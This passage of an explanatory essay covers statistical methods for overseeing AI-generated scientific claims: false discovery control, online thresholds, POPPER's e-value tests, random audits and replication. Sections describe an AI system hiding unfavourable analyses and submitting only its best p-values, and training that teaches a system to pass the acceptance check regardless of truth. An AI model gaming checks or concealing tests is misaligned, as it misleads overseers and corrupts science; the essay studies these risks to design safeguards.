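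In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Among the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output.

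The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. A longer backlog also isn't necessarily bad, since a scientist with ten good ideas and time to test one is better off than a scientist with only one idea. It becomes harmful when people start relying on the ideas that haven't been tested.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) describes the same bottleneck from a developer's point of view. AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, but testing them still requires slow physical work. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and cells take time to grow even when a robot runs the experiment. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, adds that peer review and clinical trials can't easily expand as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas.

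### Controlling false discoveries in a batch

Overseers can at least limit how many flukes they accept, using methods that statisticians developed long before AI scientist systems existed. Suppose the AI system submits ten targets together, each with a p-value from one experiment. Seven of them have p-values of 0.05 or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995, is stricter than accepting all seven. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below a level the overseer chooses, here 5%:

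1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank a cutoff equal to the rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its cutoff.
4. Accept that target and every target ranked above it.

| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | Meets its cutoff? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Accept |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Accept |
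| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Accept |
| 4 (KX7) | 0.022 | 0.020 | No | Accept |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Accept |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | Reject |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No | Reject |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No | Reject |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.045 | No | Reject |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.050 | No | Reject |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its cutoff, so the overseer accepts the first five targets. These include KX7, which misses its own cutoff but passes because the target below it meets its cutoff. Accepting the first five amounts to applying a threshold of 0.025 to all ten targets. If all ten were false, 0.25 of them would pass that threshold on average, which is 5% of the five accepted.

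This protection also makes the overseer miss real discoveries. In the original example of 1,000 targets, of which 100 were true, the usual threshold of 0.05 gave 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If the test results follow a normal distribution, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff would be about 0.002, and the overseer would accept about 39 true targets and 2 false ones. For the AI's list of 10,000 targets, of which 1% were true, the overseer would accept only about 11 of the 100 true targets and, on average, less than one false target. Adding weak ideas to a list therefore makes the good ones less likely to be accepted.

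An overseer can accept a rate above 5% when acting on a false finding would have minor consequences. The rate is an average across all accepted findings, so some are more likely to be false than it suggests. In the 1,000-target example, a target that only just met the cutoff would have about a 14% chance of being false.

### Controlling false discoveries in a stream

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an AI system may submit claims every day for years. With *online* methods, overseers can accept or reject each claim as it arrives. These methods set an allowance for false positives. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some.

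Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built software around one such method, called LORD. It sets the threshold for test number t as follows:

threshold = W₀ × γ(t) + (α − W₀) × [γ(t − τ₁) + γ(t − τ₂) + …]

α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the earlier discoveries. The γ values are a fixed series of shrinking fractions that sum to at most 1. The first part of the formula allocates the starting budget, and the second allocates the reward from each earlier discovery, most of it soon after that discovery.

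Sargsyan illustrates this with five invented p-values from an AI system tasked with improving a program that classifies wines. The target rate is 5% and the starting budget is 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Reject |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Reject |

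The second threshold is about nine times the first because a discovery came just before it. The second result still fails, though it would have passed at 0.05. Without discoveries, the thresholds soon become very strict. By the same formula, if the first 99 targets on a list had all failed, KX7 in hundredth place would need a p-value of about 0.000002. The most plausible targets should therefore go first.

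Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false. With LORD, 1.1% were false, well under the 5% target. But LORD found only 29% of the 200 real effects (about 58), compared with 64% (about 128) for the fixed threshold.

Some of this loss comes from deciding on each claim immediately. Under the same assumptions, an overseer who waited for all 2,000 results and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would find about 79 real effects, with a false discovery rate of about 4.5%. Judging claims in batches is therefore better when nobody needs an immediate answer. A laboratory that plans its experiments every three months could judge each quarter's claims together.

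### POPPER's sequential tests

Both methods need a p-value for each claim, but a claim such as "KX7 drives pancreatic tumours" doesn't come with one. POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, uses AI agents to turn a broad claim into specific tests. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a cycle of four steps:

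1. One agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the claim is true. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves, so it can't pick a test that it already knows will succeed.
2. A second model checks that the test is relevant to the claim.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value.
4. The system adds the result to the evidence so far, then accepts the claim, runs another test or gives up after a set number.

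The system has to combine several p-values and may stop whenever the evidence looks good, which would normally inflate false positives. To avoid this, it converts each p-value into an *e-value*, which is like the payout on a $1 bet against the assumption that there is no effect. The odds are set so that the bet makes no profit on average if that assumption is right. The gambler stakes the whole payout on the next test, so the e-values multiply. If there is no effect, the chance of the total ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10, so an overseer who allows a 10% false-positive rate can accept the claim as soon as it does.

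One of the paper's examples tests the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The system converts each p-value to an e-value using e = 0.5/√p, then multiplies it into a running total that starts at 1. The first test looked for physical interactions between ZAP70's protein and related proteins and gave p = 1.0, which cut the total to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity correlated with that of related genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third gave no p-value, but the published final total implies that the system halved the running total anyway. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which brought the total to 30.8, and the system accepted the claim.

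Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10%. It wrongly accepted 8–10% of the false hypotheses and correctly accepted 58–64% of the true ones. On one of the sets, POPPER was almost ten times faster than nine computational biologists and did about as well, though nine people are too few to rule out a real difference.

The guarantee depends on the proposed tests being fair, meaning that if the main claim is false, the effect being tested must be absent in every test. This is its weakest point. If an agent tested whether patients with more KX7 protein die sooner, POPPER could collect strong evidence for a real correlation and wrongly accept that KX7 drives tumours.

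The reported false-positive rates don't cover this problem, because Huang and colleagues made their false hypotheses by shuffling the data, which removes misleading correlations along with genuine ones. Their analysis of POPPER's failures suggests that the problem is common. In 17% of the failures, the test didn't follow from the claim, and in 36% the agent misread a p-value. The choice of AI model also mattered. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may design better tests.

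#### From one claim to a thousand

POPPER limits the false-positive rate for each claim but not the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. It accepted 58% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses and 8.2% of the false ones. At those rates, it would accept 58 of the 100 true targets in the KX7 example and 74 of the 900 false ones, so more than half of the accepted targets would be false.

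An overseer can fix this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among 1,000 claims, the overseer accepts a claim only if its e-value is at least 10,000 divided by the number of claims accepted. ZAP70's total e-value of 30.8 was enough for a single claim, but among 1,000 claims it would be enough only if at least 325 had e-values that high.

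The e-value version's guarantee also holds however the claims are related. That matters when an AI system tests 1,000 genes on the same patients, because one unusual group of patients could affect many of the results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the e-value version on AI agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. Without control, 40–95% of the patterns the agents reported were false. The e-value procedure reduced the rate to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The size of the effect could be quite different for biomedical claims.

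### What error control cannot fix

All these methods assume that the p-values are valid. In one of Sargsyan's experiments, a common but flawed test gave p-values below 0.0001 for three ways of improving the wine program. All three passed LORD's thresholds, although LORD kept its budget correctly throughout. The test had treated 30 overlapping samples as independent, much like counting 12 dishes from one flask as 12 experiments. A valid test gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for the same three. When there was no effect, the flawed test gave a positive result 37% of the time instead of 5%.

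Undisclosed tests cause the same problem. If an AI system runs 20 independent analyses of each target and submits only the best, the overseer sees only 1,000 of the 20,000 p-values. At the cutoff of 0.002 from the earlier example, about 36 false targets would pass instead of 2.

Sargsyan's software makes it harder to hide tests because the AI doesn't run the final one. The AI writes code to explore one part of the data, and then a fixed program tests the result on another part and updates the budget. A separate component, which Sargsyan tested on its own, removes the reserved data from the environment where the AI's code runs, so the code can't read them. This wouldn't help with a public data set that the model can get elsewhere.

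None of these corrections can fix biased measurements, since collecting more data with a faulty kit will only make the p-value smaller. A very small p-value from mice also doesn't make the result apply to patients if the mouse tumours depend on KX7 and the patients' tumours don't.

### Auditing a random sample

An overseer can measure how often a system is right instead of relying on assumptions about the tests. The overseer picks some of the system's claims at random, has an independent laboratory test them thoroughly, and uses the success rate as an estimate for the rest.

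If 8 of 20 audited claims hold up, the success rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. If 40 of 100 hold up, the interval narrows to 31–50%. At the cancer project's average of $53,000 per experiment, auditing 20 claims would cost about $1.1 million and auditing 100 would cost $5.3 million. Whether the extra precision is worth the money depends on how likely a claim must be to hold up before a follow-up is worthwhile. If the threshold is 10%, 20 claims are enough, because the whole interval is above it. If the threshold is 50%, even 100 claims are barely enough, because the top of the interval is only just below it.

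If replications detect 80% of true claims and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones, a 40% success rate implies that about 47% of the claims are true.

The audit sample has to be drawn at random because the claims that are easiest to test, or most exciting, may not be typical. Suppose a system has made 1,000 claims, of which 200 have strong support and are true 80% of the time, while the other 800 are true 30% of the time. Overall, 40% of the claims are true, but a developer who sampled only the well-supported ones would report 80%. Someone other than the developer should therefore draw the sample, after the system has submitted its claims.

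The laboratory also has to finish the tests it starts. If it abandons 5 of the 20 tests and 8 of the remaining 15 succeed, the success rate for all 20 could be from 40% to 65%, before allowing for chance. The cancer project never completed most of its planned experiments. An audit could reduce this problem by excluding unworkable experiments before the draw, but its result would then apply only to the kinds of claims that remained.

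The overseer should sample from the claims that the decision is about. A sample of untested hypotheses estimates the base rate, while a sample of claims that have passed a first experiment estimates the positive predictive value. Auditing some of the claims that the first experiment rejected would also show how many real targets it misses.

#### Separate records for each field and model version

An overall success rate can hide large differences between types of claim. An audit of 100 claims with 40 successes might include 35 successes among 50 proposals to reuse approved drugs (70%) and 5 among 50 new drug targets (10%). The second rate is the relevant one for KX7. But smaller groups give less certain estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for 5 successes in 50 runs from about 4% to 21%. An overseer who split 100 claims among ten diseases would learn very little about the success rate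 for any one disease.

Model versions are harder to deal with. Developers may replace a model within months, so a thorough audit could describe a system that nobody uses any more. Faster tests in cells would help when the claim is about cells. An overseer could also ask each new version to judge the claims from earlier audits, as long as the results had stayed private. That would show whether the new version is better at recognising sound claims, but not whether it is better at proposing them.

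### When developers train a system to pass the check

A good record may also stop being informative if developers start using the check to train the system. Developers train many AI models with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward is an overseer's acceptance, training strengthens whatever gets claims accepted, whether or not they are true.

Suppose 10% of an AI system's claims are true, and a check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Half of the accepted claims are then true. Now suppose that after training, the system presents its claims so well that the check passes 95% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Only 17% of the accepted claims are then true. But the share of all claims that pass has tripled, from 18% to about 55%, which a developer could present as an improvement.

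This can happen without any intention to deceive. If the check is whether a compound slows tumour cells in a dish, training could favour compounds that poison cells of every kind. These would slow the tumour cells but be useless as drugs. The system could also learn to propose only small variations on known targets, which would make its claims safer but less useful.

Cornelio and colleagues point to a related weakness in training on questions with answers that a computer can check. The reward depends only on the final answer, and models sometimes reach right answers through wrong reasoning. In some studies, models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a model learned what the reward was meant to teach. This evidence applies only indirectly to biology, which has no such answer key. Google DeepMind describes a similar problem with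 grant applications. The more an agent tailors an application to the funder's criteria and recent winners, the less it reflects the scientist's own thinking.

The remedy is to keep the audit separate from the training. A developer could train the system on most of its laboratory results, which should improve its ideas, while an overseer kept a random share hidden from the developer. The audit should also use a different test from the one that decides acceptance. For example, if compounds are accepted after tests in the usual tumour cells, the auditors could test them in healthy cells and in a second type of tumour. A widening gap between the share of claims accepted and the share that pass the audit would suggest that the system was learning to pass the acceptance test. After any major retraining, the overseer should treat the system's earlier audit results as weak evidence until a new audit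 supports them.

### Getting more out of limited testing

Choosing tests well is the least expensive way to keep up. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that tests should be chosen by how plausible a claim is, how much it would cost to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. The table shows how this might work for three claims, assuming that the tests are always right and that wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim costs $1 million. Without a test, the overseer would accept any claim that was more likely true than false and reject the others. The value of a test is $1 million multiplied by the chance that this decision would be wrong.

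| Claim | Chance it is true | Value of a test | Cost of the test | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-supported target | 90% | $100,000 | $53,000 | $1.90 |
| KX7 after one positive paper | 47% | $470,000 | $53,000 | $8.90 |
| An unlikely target with a cheap cell test | 7% | $70,000 | $5,000 | $14.00 |

The well-supported target comes last because a test would probably not change the decision. The unlikely one comes first only because its test is cheap. This kind of ranking depends on accurate probabilities, and AI forecasts of laboratory results are still weak. It could also repeatedly pass over unfamiliar ideas that the forecaster underrates. Reserving perhaps a tenth of the tests for randomly chosen claims would reveal such mistakes and also provide the audit sample.

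The same reasoning applies to replication. Errington and colleagues note that only a small part of the literature strongly influences later research and investment, so a modest amount of money spent on that part could make a large difference. For AI-generated claims, that would mean replicating the few that other projects are about to build on.

#### Registries of null results

A registry of failed experiments could save laboratories from testing the same bad target twice. Much of this information already exists but is never published. Errington and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists publish the data from only 26% of the animals used in life science experiments. Registering studies before they begin would at least show which ones had taken place. It also helps when journals accept papers before the results are known. In one comparison, 56% of the main results in such papers were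 negative, versus 4% in similar ordinary articles.

A registry needs to record each experiment's size as well as its result, because small experiments often miss real effects. An AI system that treated every recorded failure alike would discard real targets.

#### Funded replication

Registries help laboratories avoid some tests, but the rest still need funding. Ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now has an agency-wide replication initiative, and its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) asked for ways to identify research that is ready for replication. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check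 anything* (2026) criticises the agency for asking its own grantees whether it should audit them.

Money alone won't quickly create the capacity to replicate findings. Of the 97 Brazilian laboratories that signed up for that country's replication project, 75 joined and 56 finished. The project's coordinators told eLife that most academic laboratories aren't used to following a fixed protocol and can't develop that ability from scratch on demand. They recommend building dedicated teams to confirm important findings while most laboratories continue with exploratory work. Such teams would be well suited to random audits because they would have no stake in the claims they tested.

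#### Automated laboratories

Robots could increase the number of tests far more than extra grants could, but only for some kinds of experiment. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automation so far works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Google DeepMind says automated laboratories are expensive and at an early stage, and wants governments to fund shared ones. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network. Google DeepMind also suggests public research bodies rent out bench space and equipment time, which could help sooner because the facilities already exist.

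The company is funding some independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with its AI agents. This adds testing capacity, but the results would be weak evidence of the system's overall record unless somebody chose the hypotheses at random and published the failures.

More automated tests also produce more false positives, so a robotic laboratory would need the same error control as any other source of claims. Its mistakes could share a cause. If every experiment used cells from the same contaminated batch, repeating the tests on the same robots would repeat the error, and only a laboratory with its own cells would be likely to find it.
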